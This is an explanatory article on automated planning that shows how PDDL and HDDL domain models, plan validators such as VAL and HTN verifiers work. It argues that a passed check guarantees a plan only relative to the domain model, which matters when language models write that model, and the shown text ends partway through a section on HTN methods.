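# What symbolic plan verification guarantees when language models write the domain model

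## Domain models, task hierarchies and plan validators

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to compute a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal. A symbolic planner works from a domain model, which is a formal description of which facts can hold, what each action requires and what it changes. People have traditionally written domain models by hand, but in the last few years researchers have also asked large language models to write them. These researchers leave searching for or checking plans to conventional programs whose behaviour they can reason about mathematically.

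### Facts, actions and plans

In classical planning, the simplest form, a state is a set of facts. Whatever is in the set is true and whatever is missing from it is false. Take a delivery domain with one truck, one package and two locations, a depot and a shop. Two kinds of fact are enough: at(x, y), meaning that x is at y, and sameCity(a, b), meaning that two locations lie in the same city. The starting state contains four facts:

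at(truck1, depot), at(pkg1, depot), sameCity(depot, shop), sameCity(shop, depot)

The goal is a condition on the final state, in this case at(pkg1, shop).

An action schema is a template for an action, with parameters that stand for objects. It lists preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen; add effects, which the action makes true; and delete effects, which the action makes false. Replacing the parameters with actual objects gives a concrete action. The delivery domain needs three schemas, which follow the logistics example in *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025), a paper about a planner that consults ChatGPT.

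| Action schema | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| loadTruck(t, p, l) | at(t, l), at(p, l) | at(p, t) | at(p, l) |
| drive(t, s, d) | at(t, s), sameCity(s, d) | at(t, d) | at(t, s) |
| unloadTruck(t, p, l) | at(t, l), at(p, t) | at(p, l) | at(p, t) |

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues print only the main conditions and effects, to save space. The table adds the delete effects and gives unloadTruck in full, which mirrors loadTruck. A loaded package's location is the truck, so the package moves with it and drive needs no effect on packages.

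The standard rule for executing an action, in the notation of Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *HDDL*, is

$$\gamma(s, a) = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$$

If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, the next state is *s* with the delete effects of *a* removed and then its add effects added. Any fact in neither list of effects carries over unchanged. If the preconditions do not hold, there is no next state.

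Delete effects are easy to overlook because a person describing a delivery in English would rarely mention them. Everyone knows that a truck that has driven to the shop is no longer at the depot. But the formalism treats any set of facts as a state, including one with the truck in both places, and only the delete effect of drive prevents the search from reaching that state.

A plan is a sequence of concrete actions. It solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. For the delivery problem the obvious plan is to load, drive and unload:

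| Step | Action | Facts the action requires | Positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | at(truck1, depot), at(pkg1, depot) |
| 1 | loadTruck(truck1, pkg1, depot) | at(truck1, depot), at(pkg1, depot) | at(truck1, depot), at(pkg1, truck1) |
| 2 | drive(truck1, depot, shop) | at(truck1, depot), sameCity(depot, shop) | at(truck1, shop), at(pkg1, truck1) |
| 3 | unloadTruck(truck1, pkg1, shop) | at(truck1, shop), at(pkg1, truck1) | at(truck1, shop), at(pkg1, shop) |

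The two sameCity facts hold throughout because no action changes them. If the shop were in a different city, the starting state would contain neither fact, so the truck could never leave the depot and the problem would have no solution.

### PDDL

Planning researchers write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. According to Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, an early design decision was to split the description in two. The domain file holds the predicates and action schemas. In it, drive looks like this:

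```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?s ?d - location)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?s) (sameCity ?s ?d))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?d) (not (at ?t ?s))))
```

A question mark introduces a parameter, the word after the dash gives its type, and "not" inside the effect marks a delete effect. The problem file holds the objects, the starting state and the goal:

```
(:objects truck1 - truck pkg1 - package depot shop - location)
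(:init (at truck1 depot) (at pkg1 depot)
       (sameCity depot shop) (sameCity shop depot))
(:goal (at pkg1 shop))
```

The sameCity relation appears in both directions because, as Fox and Long explain, a problem file has to list symmetric relations exhaustively. An error in a problem file affects only that problem, but one domain file can serve any number of problem files, and an error in it affects them all.

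### Compound tasks and methods

People usually think of a delivery as a single task, "get this package to the shop", and then work out the loads and drives it requires. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning builds this into the domain model. Besides actions, the model has compound tasks, which cannot be executed directly, and methods. Each method gives one way to break a compound task into subtasks and the conditions under which that way applies. The planner starts from one or more tasks and applies methods until only actions remain. Replacing a task with its subtasks is called decomposition.

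In the delivery domain the compound task is truckTransport(p, s, d): take package p from s to d by truck. HDDL, the Hierarchical Domain Definition Language that Höller and colleagues proposed as an extension of PDDL, expresses the task and its method as follows:

```
(:task truckTransport
  :parameters (?p - package ?s ?d - location))

(:method truckTransportM
  :parameters (?p - package ?s ?d - location ?t - truck)
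  :task (truckTransport ?p ?s ?d)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?s) (sameCity ?s ?d) (at ?t ?s))
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (loadTruck ?t ?p ?s)
    (drive ?t ?s ?d)
    (unloadTruck ?t ?p ?d)))
```

The truck is a parameter of the method but not of the task. The task doesn't specify which truck to use, but the method must use one that is already at the source. HDDL requires the author to declare all such parameters so that software can catch a misspelt variable or a mismatched type.

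In HDDL, as is usual in HTN planning, a compound task is only a name with parameters and has no preconditions or effects of its own. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues add them. In their system, truckTransport has the preconditions at(p, s) and sameCity(s, d) and the declared effect at(p, d), which gives the planner something to check after a decomposition.

If the truck instead starts at the shop while the package is still at the depot, a classical planner finds a four-step plan: drive to the depot, load, drive back, unload. An HTN planner with truckTransportM as its only method finds no plan, because the method requires a truck at the package's starting location. Both planners have the same three actions, but the method rules out a plan that those actions allow. Adding a second method that first fetches the truck fixes this.

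Researchers once disputed whether methods should have this power. McDermott's maxim for PDDL was "physics, not advice", meaning that a domain model should describe how the world works and leave the search to the planner. Planning researchers long regarded task hierarchies as advice for speeding up the search. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a new track in the field's main competition, reports that this view has changed sharply. A hierarchy can also express part of the physics, including restrictions on plans that preconditions and effects cannot capture. On that view, a wrong method is as much an error in the domain model as a wrong action schema.

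### Planners and validators

A planner takes a domain model and a problem and searches for a plan. In the delivery problem, the truck can be in two places and the package in three (depot, shop, truck), so only six states are reachable and a planner is hardly needed. With ten packages there are 118,098 reachable states, and practical planners depend on methods that avoid visiting most of them. Many of these planners are provably sound, meaning that every plan they return is a solution according to the domain model they were given.

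A validator has an easier job than a planner because it doesn't have to search for a plan. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, define it as a program that takes a planning problem and a candidate plan and checks whether the plan solves the problem. It goes through the plan one action at a time, as in the step-by-step table above. Such a program can be short, which makes it easier to inspect than the planner whose output it checks and less likely to contain mistakes.

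The best-known validator for PDDL is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). VAL calls a plan valid if it is executable and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. In the delivery problem, the plan drive, load, unload is not executable, because at(truck1, depot) no longer holds once the truck has left for the shop, and loadTruck(truck1, pkg1, depot) requires it. The plan load, drive is executable but doesn't satisfy the goal, because the package is still on the truck.

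According to King's College London's documentation, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, the user supplies a domain file, a problem file and one or more plans. VAL parses and type-checks them, then runs each plan. If an action's precondition is unmet, VAL can print advice on which facts would have to change for the action to be executed. For the first faulty plan above, that fact is at(truck1, depot).

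A validator can have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Koller point out that the richer versions of PDDL, with durations and overlapping actions, have complicated and sometimes ambiguous semantics, and that VAL implements them in C++, a low-level language. They therefore built a validator with a machine-checked proof that it implements the semantics correctly. The proof guarantees that the validator applies the rules correctly to the files it receives, but not that the domain file itself is correct.

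### Three jobs for a language model

Researchers have used language models in three roles alongside planners and validators, and what a passed check means depends on the role.

One job for a language model is to propose plans. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) put a language model in a loop with external critics, which are programs or people that test each candidate plan and send back objections. They designed the loop this way because unaided models planned poorly in their tests, where only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. GPT-4 was released in 2023, so this figure is no guide to current models. External checking remains useful even if bad plans become rare, because a checker with a correct domain model still catches them.

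A language model can also translate problems for a planner to solve. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 turned an English description of a problem into a PDDL problem file, which a classical planner then solved. The paper assumes that a human expert has supplied the domain file. When the prompt contained no example, GPT-4 wrote a block-stacking problem file that used a predicate missing from the domain file and omitted the fact that one block was on the table. With one worked example in the prompt, the system solved 90% of the block-stacking problems, but without the example it solved no problems in any of the seven domains tested.

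The third job is to write the domain model. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 short English descriptions of actions and asked for PDDL schemas, one action at a time. GPT-4 invented predicates as needed and could reuse them for later actions. They then repeated the process with the full list of predicates, because a predicate introduced for one action could reveal a precondition that GPT-4 had missed in another. The resulting model covered 41 actions in three domains. They expected it to contain errors, and had a syntax checker and human experts correct it before any planner used it.

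Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, survey about 80 papers and reports on the second and third jobs. They judge that building a domain is inherently harder than specifying a single problem. It is also where the most labour could be saved. Someone has to identify every precondition and effect, including deletions, and write them in a language that few people outside the field can read. HTN planning also requires a method for every compound task in every situation where it can be decomposed. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues see this as an instance of the "knowledge engineering bottleneck", a long-standing problem for AI systems that rely on hand-written knowledge. Kambhampati and colleagues describe language models as in effect replacing the knowledge engineer, provided that people check and refine what the models produce.

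Guan and colleagues also argue that a language model trained on a large part of the web should be better at stating what an action requires and changes than at putting actions in the right order, which a planner can do instead. They add that this approach takes less human effort, because a person corrects the domain model only once, at the beginning, whereas someone supervising a language model that writes plans has to inspect every plan.

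Guan and colleagues gave their corrected domain models to a planner and also used them to validate plans that a language model had proposed. In the second case, a language model wrote both the plan and, apart from the corrections, the domain model that the plan had to satisfy. The validator works the same way whoever wrote the domain model. Given the three delivery schemas, VAL traces load, drive and unload through them, finds every precondition satisfied and reports a valid plan. This raises the question of what a passed check shows when a language model wrote the domain model.

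## What it means for a planner to be sound

A plan that passes a validator solves the problem as the files describe it. Soundness, the guarantee that researchers prove about planners, also applies only to the problem as described.

### Soundness, completeness and optimality

Let $M$ be the domain model, $s_0$ the starting state and $G$ the set of facts that make up the goal. If $Sol(M, s_0, G)$ stands for the set of all plans that solve the problem, a planner is sound when, for every $M$, $s_0$ and $G$,

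$$\text{the planner returns } \pi \text{ on input } (M, s_0, G) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \in Sol(M, s_0, G)$$

A planner is sound if every plan it returns for a model $M$ is valid in $M$. Validity is defined by the same model the planner searches, so an error in $M$ can't make a sound planner unsound. The definition covers every possible $M$, including one in which trucks can be in two places at once. Soundness therefore holds whether a language model or an expert writes the domain file, and for that reason it is not evidence that the file is correct.

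A planner is complete if, given enough time and memory, it returns a plan whenever $Sol(M, s_0, G)$ is not empty. Soundness does not imply completeness. For example, a program that returns "no plan" for every problem is sound, because it never returns a wrong plan, but it is not complete. An optimal planner returns a plan with the lowest cost in $Sol(M, s_0, G)$. In the simplest case, the cost is the number of actions. All three properties are relative to $M$.

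A validator only has to decide whether one given sequence belongs to $Sol(M, s_0, G)$. As Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification*, this takes polynomial time for classical planning, because the validator steps through the plan once. (A hierarchical plan must also come from the task hierarchy, which makes the check harder.) Checking that no shorter plan exists is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. A plan that VAL accepts as valid may therefore not be the shortest one.

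### Bugs in planners and validators

Even this narrow guarantee depends on correct code. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports that VAL sometimes accepted incorrect plans. In one case, for a predicate P, VAL treated the precondition (P OA OB) as satisfied when the state contained only (P O AOB), a different fact whose object names also run together as OAOB. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 benchmark instances. The wrong verdicts had not shown up on the planning competition's benchmarks.

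Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote their own validator in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if a small trusted core can derive every step. Their definition of a valid plan is 50 lines long, versus 224 lines of code in VAL, though they call the comparison only indicative. They then proved that the validator reports success if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid by that definition. The proof doesn't cover the parser that reads the files or the command-line interface that prints the result.

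Planners can also have bugs that affect completeness. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) describes a verified translation of planning problems into logical formulas. Comparing a leading planner with this translation showed that the planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a given length existed.

Programmers can find and fix all of these bugs without knowing anything about trucks, but they need that knowledge to tell whether the drive action has the right effects.

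### The premise that no validator checks

Someone who carries out a validated plan relies on a longer argument than the one the validator has checked. Its premises are:

1. The validator's code is correct, so the plan really is in $Sol(M, s_0, G)$.
2. The starting state matches the actual situation, and the goal captures what the user wants.
3. Whenever $M$ allows an action, someone can actually perform it, and it has the effects on which later actions and the goal depend.
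4. Nothing else interferes while the plan is running.

If all four premises hold, the plan works. A verified validator ensures the first. No validator can check the third, because its only information about the actions is $M$. Validators can't check the second or fourth either, but a failure of the third puts every problem that uses the domain file at risk.

The gap between a planner's model and the real world is an old concern in robotics. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, separated the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and actions from the robot's descriptions of them. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, use "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification and "validation" for checking that its models accurately represent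 what the human experts know and want. They warn that modelling errors can produce plans that are correct for the planning domain but useless in the real world.

Their own planner, which prepares long-term plans for the European Space Agency's Mars Express spacecraft, shows how easily this could happen. Maintenance windows have to be between two and five orbits apart. The engineers knew the domain model didn't contain this rule and enforced it with a separate solver written for the mission. A plan with windows six orbits apart could therefore satisfy the whole domain model and still break this rule.

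Vladimir Lifschitz stated premise 3 precisely in a soundness theorem published in 1987. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020), in *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, released a machine-checked version, in a file titled *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*. It treats a real action as a function that takes one state of the world to the next and may be undefined in some states. A description of an action is sound for that function if three things are true in every state that satisfies the preconditions:

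- The action is possible.
- Every true fact outside the delete list stays true.
- Every fact in the add list is true afterwards.

If every description meets this standard and the starting state is right, any plan that the formalism accepts can run in the world, and the final state it predicts is correct. (Their version adds conditions on false facts, because it allows negative preconditions.)

The file then proves that well-formed PDDL actions meet the standard. The proof takes the "real" action to be the function that the schema itself defines, so the description fits the action whatever the schema contains. That was enough for Abdulaziz and Lammich, who wanted to catch mistakes in their definition of PDDL. But if a schema is meant to describe actual trucks, someone still has to establish premise 3.

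### Permissive and restrictive errors

Premise 3 doesn't require a perfect model. Modelling errors fall into two classes, and only one of them lets bad plans through. A permissive error allows the model to accept plans that fail in the real domain. A restrictive error makes the model reject plans that would work. As long as preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, each kind of slip in an action schema belongs to one class:

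| Error | Class | Example in the delivery domain | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Permissive | drive doesn't require sameCity(s, d) | Trucks can drive to other cities |
| Missing delete effect | Permissive | drive doesn't delete at(t, s) | The truck is in two places |
| Spurious add effect | Permissive | unloadTruck also adds at(p, t) | The truck can unload the same package again elsewhere |
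| Superfluous precondition | Restrictive | drive requires hasFuel(t), which no file or action makes true | The truck never moves |
| Superfluous delete effect | Restrictive | loadTruck also deletes at(t, l) | The truck has no location after loading |
| Missing add effect | Restrictive | unloadTruck doesn't add at(p, l) | The package never arrives |

Facts that an action doesn't mention carry over unchanged, so a missing delete effect leaves a fact true when it should have become false. *STRIPS, a retrospective* calls this carry-over rule the "STRIPS assumption", after the early planner whose action format PDDL inherited.

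A single mistake can produce one error of each class. If drive adds at(t, s) where it should add at(t, d), it has a spurious add effect, which is permissive, and lacks a necessary one, which is restrictive. Including an action that doesn't exist in reality is also a permissive error, and omitting one that does is a restrictive error. A permissive error doesn't necessarily invalidate every plan. If drive lacks its delete effect, the plan load, drive, unload for a single package still works, because no step after drive depends on the truck's old location.

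### Why restrictive errors let no bad plan through

Suppose that the real domain also follows preconditions, add effects and delete effects, and mark these with a star. In a model with only restrictive errors, every action $a$ satisfies

$$pre^*(a) \subseteq pre(a), \qquad add(a) \subseteq add^*(a), \qquad del^*(a) \subseteq del(a)$$

where $\subseteq$ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The model may demand too much, add too little and delete too much. Assume also that the starting state and the goal are right.

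Take any plan that the model accepts. Let $s_i$ be the state after $i$ actions according to the model, and $w_i$ the actual state of the world after the same actions. The proof shows by induction that

$$s_i \subseteq w_i$$

at every step: everything that is true in the model is true in the world.

At the start, $s_0 = w_0$, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds after $i$ actions and the next action is $a$. The model accepts the plan, so $pre(a) \subseteq s_i$. Therefore

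$$pre^*(a) \subseteq pre(a) \subseteq s_i \subseteq w_i$$

and the action's real preconditions hold in the world. After the action,

$$s_{i+1} = (s_i \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a) \;\subseteq\; (w_i \setminus del^*(a)) \cup add^*(a) = w_{i+1}$$

Any fact that the model keeps after an action was already true in the world, and it stays true there because the real action deletes only facts that the model also deletes. The real action also adds every fact that the model adds. So if the claim holds before a step, it holds after it. At the end of the plan, $G \subseteq s_n \subseteq w_n$, so the goal holds in the world and the plan works.

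In such a model, the state can lose true facts as the plan proceeds, but it never gains false ones. The starting state can also omit true facts, because the proof needs only $s_0 \subseteq w_0$. A false fact there would violate this condition, and the proof would fail at its first step.

A model with only permissive errors gives the opposite guarantee. It accepts every plan that works, so if a complete planner reports that no plan exists, no plan works in the world either. A model with both kinds of error has neither guarantee. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) applies the same pair of ideas to learned models, calling a model sound if all its solutions are solutions in the true model, and complete if it has all of the true model's solutions. "Sound" there describes the domain model, whereas a planner can be sound even when its domain model is wrong.

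*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) defines a stricter property, safety. A model is safe if, whenever it allows an action, the real domain also allows it and the resulting state is the same. A model with a missing add effect isn't safe, although by the proof above it accepts no failing plan. The paper also shows how to learn a safe model from records of past executions. The basic algorithm starts with every possible precondition and no effects. It then drops a precondition when an action succeeded without it, and adds an effect when one appears in the records. The learned model can leave solvable problems unsolved, but plans made with it don't fail. On twelve competition domains, a version for parameterised actions recovered the real model from at most two recorded executions.

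This works because the algorithm can observe every fact before and after each action and assumes that actions always have the same effects. A language model that writes a schema from an English description has no such observations, and nothing in the procedure ensures that its errors only make the schema too restrictive. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, the preconditions that GPT-4 missed made its schemas too permissive.

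### Where negative preconditions break the proof

PDDL also allows preconditions that require a fact to be false. Suppose each location in the delivery domain has one loading bay. Driving to a location d requires taken(d) to be false, and drive adds taken(d) on arrival. If a language model leaves out this add effect, that is a restrictive error according to the table.

The first truck drives from the depot to the shop. This makes taken(shop) true in the world but not in the model, because the model is missing that add effect. A second truck then drives to the shop from a garage in the same city. The model allows this bad plan because taken(shop) is absent from its state, even though the bay is already occupied.

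The claim $s_i \subseteq w_i$ is still true here, but satisfying the model's preconditions no longer guarantees that the real ones are satisfied, because $w_i$ can contain facts that $s_i$ lacks. For the same reason, a negative goal can hold in $s_i$ but not in $w_i$.

The usual remedy in planning is to replace the negative condition with a positive one. Let free(d) be true exactly when taken(d) is false, and let drive require free(d) and delete it on arrival. The language model's omission then becomes a missing delete effect, which the table correctly lists as permissive. The classification therefore works with negation only after this rewriting. Without it, an error in a fact that appears only in negative conditions has the opposite effect from the one in the table, and a fact that appears in both positive and negative conditions must be tracked exactly. Juba and colleagues' definition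 of safety avoids this problem because it requires the resulting states to be identical.

### How optimal planners select permissive errors

How much harm a permissive error does depends on who chooses the plan. An example is the delivery domain with all its preconditions positive again, but with the delete effect missing from drive. The truck starts at the depot, and there are now two packages, one that has to go from the depot to the shop and one that has to go from the shop to the depot.

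In the real domain the shortest plan has six actions. Each package needs a load and an unload, and the truck has to drive to the shop and back. In the faulty model five actions are enough:

| Step | Action | Truck's location in the faulty model | Truck's actual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loadTruck(truck1, pkg1, depot) | depot | depot |
| 2 | drive(truck1, depot, shop) | depot and shop | shop |
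| 3 | unloadTruck(truck1, pkg1, shop) | depot and shop | shop |
| 4 | loadTruck(truck1, pkg2, shop) | depot and shop | shop |
| 5 | unloadTruck(truck1, pkg2, depot) | depot and shop | shop: the action fails |

The plan doesn't include driving the truck back because, in the model, the truck never left. VAL, given the same domain file, reports the plan as valid. The faulty model allows these five actions in nine orders. All nine are optimal plans under the model, but they fail because solving the real problem takes at least six actions.

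The correct six-action plan is also valid in the faulty model. If a dispatcher proposed it, the validator would accept it and the delivery would succeed. But an optimal planner never returns this plan, because the faulty model also allows one that scores better on the planner's objective.

The truck example generalizes. Let $c_M$ be the lowest cost of any plan the model accepts and $c^*$ the lowest cost of any plan that works, with costs counted the same way in both. Every plan that works costs at least $c^*$, so if $c_M < c^*$, no optimal plan for the model works. An optimal planner is then certain to return a plan that fails, however many working plans the model also accepts. If the model has only permissive errors, $c_M$ can't exceed $c^*$, and when the two are equal, at least one optimal plan works, though the planner may return another that doesn't.

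The missing effect is only one short expression in the domain file, and the planner still produces correct plans for every delivery that involves a single package and starts with the truck beside it. A developer who tried only such problems would see nothing wrong. But the planner compares the cost of all the plans that the model allows, so it will find a shortcut nobody thought to look for. Planners that stop at the first plan they find are less likely to do this, but many of them use estimates of how many steps remain to guide the search, so they also tend to find short plans.

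The extreme case is a problem with no real solution, because any plan the planner returns for it will fail. If the shop is in another city, for example, the correct model has no plan for delivering the package there. But if the model omits the sameCity precondition from drive, a sound planner returns the plan load, drive, unload.

### Solvable problems that come back as unsolvable

A restrictive error can instead make the planner report that a solvable problem has no plan. Suppose the only error in the single-package example is an unnecessary precondition, hasFuel(truck1), on drive. The trucks in this domain always have fuel, so the people who wrote the problem file never mentioned it. In the model, the truck therefore can't leave the depot, and the planner finds only two reachable states, one with the package on the ground and one with it on the truck. It reports that no plan exists. The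 planner is sound and complete, and its report is true of the model, but three actions solve the problem in the real domain.

A separate checker can confirm such a report by checking a certificate of unsolvability. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends machine-checked certification to problems in which actions take time. A certificate, like a plan, is valid only relative to the domain model, so it would confirm that a truck without hasFuel can't deliver the package under that model.

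This failure is easy to notice, because a developer who requests an obviously possible delivery and gets "no plan" will look for the cause. But deleting preconditions until the planner returns a plan can replace this visible restrictive error with a permissive one that stays hidden until a truck fails to arrive.

Sometimes, however, people want the result to be "no plan". Cesta and colleagues describe validating a domain model by having a program search it for a plan that violates a required property. The model passes if the search finds none. Suppose the property is that no package may reach a restricted site. The truck never moves in the model with the fuel precondition, so the search finds no violation, even though the truck can drive to the site in the real domain. When a check is meant to rule out harmful plans, restrictive errors are therefore the ones that give false reassurance.

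## What checking a hierarchical plan establishes

VAL checks whether a plan's actions lead from the starting state to the goal. A hierarchical (HTN) plan must also be one that the methods can produce. Checking this takes more computation, and an error in a method can cause the check to accept plans that don't accomplish the task.

### Executable and derivable

An HDDL problem file lists the tasks to carry out. For the delivery, this takes one line:

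```
(:htn :ordered-subtasks (and (truckTransport pkg1 depot shop)))
```

A sequence of actions solves the problem if it meets two conditions:

- It is executable, as in classical planning.
- It is derivable, so applying methods to the initial tasks until only actions remain can yield exactly these actions, in an order that the methods allow.

The preconditions of the methods used must hold too. The HDDL file may also contain a goal for the final state, as in PDDL, but this is optional (*HDDLGym*, 2025).

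The plan load, drive, unload meets both conditions because truckTransportM breaks the task into exactly those three actions. Suppose the driver instead loads the package, drives to the shop, returns to the depot, drives to the shop again and unloads. Every action is executable and the package ends up in the shop, so VAL accepts the plan if the goal is at(pkg1, shop). An HTN verifier rejects it because truckTransportM contains only one drive.

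### Why derivations are hard to find

Verifiers usually receive a bare list of actions and have to work out which action belongs to which task. This is obvious with one delivery, but with twenty running in parallel there can be a huge number of possible assignments, and the verifier has to find one that fits the methods.

Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that verifying an HTN plan is NP-complete. A correct derivation is quick to confirm, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. The problem remains NP-complete when the actions are supplied in an executable order. The proof works even for actions without preconditions or effects and a hierarchy only two levels deep, so the difficulty comes entirely from finding the derivation.

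Even a problem without compound tasks can be this hard. Suppose a depot has several job sheets, each a fixed sequence of loads and unloads, and a log of everything its workers did that day. The problem is to decide whether the log could be an interleaving of the sheets. In *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete even with just two types of action, but takes only polynomial time when the number of sheets is fixed.

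Total order also removes the difficulty. If the initial tasks and the subtasks of every method come in a fixed sequence, the methods work like the rules of a context-free grammar, the kind used to define programming languages. A compound task corresponds to a phrase, an action to a word and a plan to a sentence. Verifying the plan is then the same problem as parsing the sentence, which takes cubic time (Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues, 2022, *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems*). Doubling the length of the plan multiplies the time by about eight.

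Alternatively, the planner can output its decomposition along with the plan. The 2020 planning competition required this so that its organisers could check plans in polynomial time. The decomposition has to identify which action in the plan came from which subtask. Behnke and colleagues showed that with only a list of the methods used, matching actions that share a name to their subtasks can be NP-complete. Outputting the decomposition takes extra work for many planners because they rewrite the domain model before searching it and would have to translate the result back.

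These results assume a grounded model, in which a program has replaced all parameters with objects. HDDL files contain parameters, and grounding can make the model exponentially larger. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, measured the difficulty relative to the size of the file as written. By that measure, verification is EXPTIME-complete even when subtasks are totally ordered, so the worst cases provably take exponential time. If every method has at least one subtask, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, a class at least as hard as NP. This doesn't matter in the delivery domain, because its tasks and actions have only a few parameters each.

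### How HTN verifiers work

The first HTN verifier appeared fifteen years after VAL. In *This Is a Solution! (. . . but Is It though?)*, Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2017) left checking whether a plan can be executed to tools such as VAL, and built a program that checks whether the plan can be derived from the initial tasks. The program arranges a possible derivation in layers. The top layer holds the initial tasks, each lower layer holds the subtasks that methods substitute for tasks in the layer above, and the bottom layer must match the plan.

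The program turns this arrangement into a logical formula. Its variables stand for statements such as "this task is at position 2 of layer 1" or "this method decomposes that task". The formula requires that exactly one method decomposes each compound task, that the right subtasks appear in the next layer in a permitted order, and that actions carry over from layer to layer. A SAT solver then searches for true and false values that satisfy the formula. If it finds them, they describe a complete derivation.

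If it finds none, a derivation with more layers might still exist, so the verifier needs a limit beyond which extra layers can't help. A simple one is

$$2 \cdot |\pi| \cdot (|C| + 1)$$

where $|\pi|$ is the number of actions in the plan and $|C|$ the number of compound tasks. For three actions and one compound task the limit is 12, although the delivery needs only one layer below the initial task. Behnke and colleagues found tighter limits, up to a thousand times lower on some benchmark domains. Without them, many of the formulas would have had over a billion clauses.

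Parsing-based verifiers start from the actions and work upwards. For totally ordered methods, they can use the CYK algorithm, a standard way to parse context-free grammars. It goes through every stretch of the plan, from shortest to longest, and records which tasks could have produced it. In the delivery plan, it records truckTransport for the stretch load, drive, unload. This stretch is the whole plan and truckTransport is the initial task, so the plan is derivable.

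Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues reused ordinary HTN planners instead. Their program adds facts to the domain model so that the actions of the given plan can run only in the given order and no other action can run. The altered problem has a solution if and only if the original plan is valid. They tested this on plans from the 2020 competition, with a limit of ten minutes per plan. For totally ordered problems, their best planner gave a verdict on 99% of 10,961 valid plans and 97% of 1,406 invalid ones. A parsing-based verifier did so for 84% and 93%, respectively.

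A verifier can accept a plan after finding one derivation, but it must rule out every possible derivation to reject the plan. On partially ordered problems, a SAT-based planner confirmed 99% of the valid plans but rejected only 64 of the 138 invalid ones. Lin, Behnke and Bercher (2023), in *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning*, noticed that those 64 plans contained actions that didn't exist in the problem, so a simple search for unknown names would have caught them. Their own verifier confirmed 1,206 of 1,211 valid plans and rejected all 339 invalid plans in an enlarged test set. On these benchmarks, at least, computation is no longer much of an obstacle. A verifier that runs out of time has neither accepted nor rejected the plan.

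### When a method's precondition has to hold

Some of the verifiers in the 2022 comparison couldn't handle method preconditions. To include them, Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues made a second test set by deleting all method preconditions from the models. The number of invalid plans fell from 1,406 to 1,063 for totally ordered problems and from 138 to 106 for partially ordered ones. The actions and plans were the same, so 375 plans became valid only because the method preconditions were gone. Leaving out a method precondition by mistake has the same effect, so it is a permissive error, like a missing precondition in an action schema.

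Even a method precondition that is in the file can have two meanings. HDDL treats it as an action without effects that comes before all the method's subtasks. If the tasks are only partially ordered, actions from another task can occur between this check and the method's first real action. Oates (2026), in *But It Was True When I Checked*, gives the example of a robot that must ship an order and maintain its loading bay. Maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it, and the shipping method requires an open bay. HDDL accepts a plan in which the robot checks that the bay is open, closes it, loads and dispatches the order, and then reopens the bay.

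SHOP2, an older HTN planner, requires the precondition to hold immediately before the method's first action, which excludes this plan. In Oates's formal version of the example, five actions can occur in 30 orders. HDDL allows all 30, while the SHOP2 reading allows 19. Lin and colleagues' verifier follows HDDL, but a parsing-based verifier from 2020 follows SHOP2's reading, so two verifiers that are each correct under their own reading can return different results for the same plan and file.

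HDDL's designers chose the weaker reading because they knew of no easy way to translate the stricter one into standard HTN planning. Oates has now found a translation that needs only two additional facts, which act as a lock between the check and the first action. To avoid the ambiguity, an author can also make the open bay a precondition of the loading action, so that every validator checks that the bay is open at the moment of loading.

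### A compound task is only a name

Suppose that whoever writes truckTransportM, a person or a language model, forgets the last step. The subtasks are now

```
:ordered-subtasks (and
    (loadTruck ?t ?p ?s)
    (drive ?t ?s ?d))
```

and the problem file asks for truckTransport(pkg1, depot, shop), without a state goal. The plan load, drive is executable, and it is exactly what the method produces. An HTN verifier therefore accepts it, although the package is still in the truck. If a dispatcher submits the correct plan, load, drive, unload, the verifier rejects it, because no method produces the unload.

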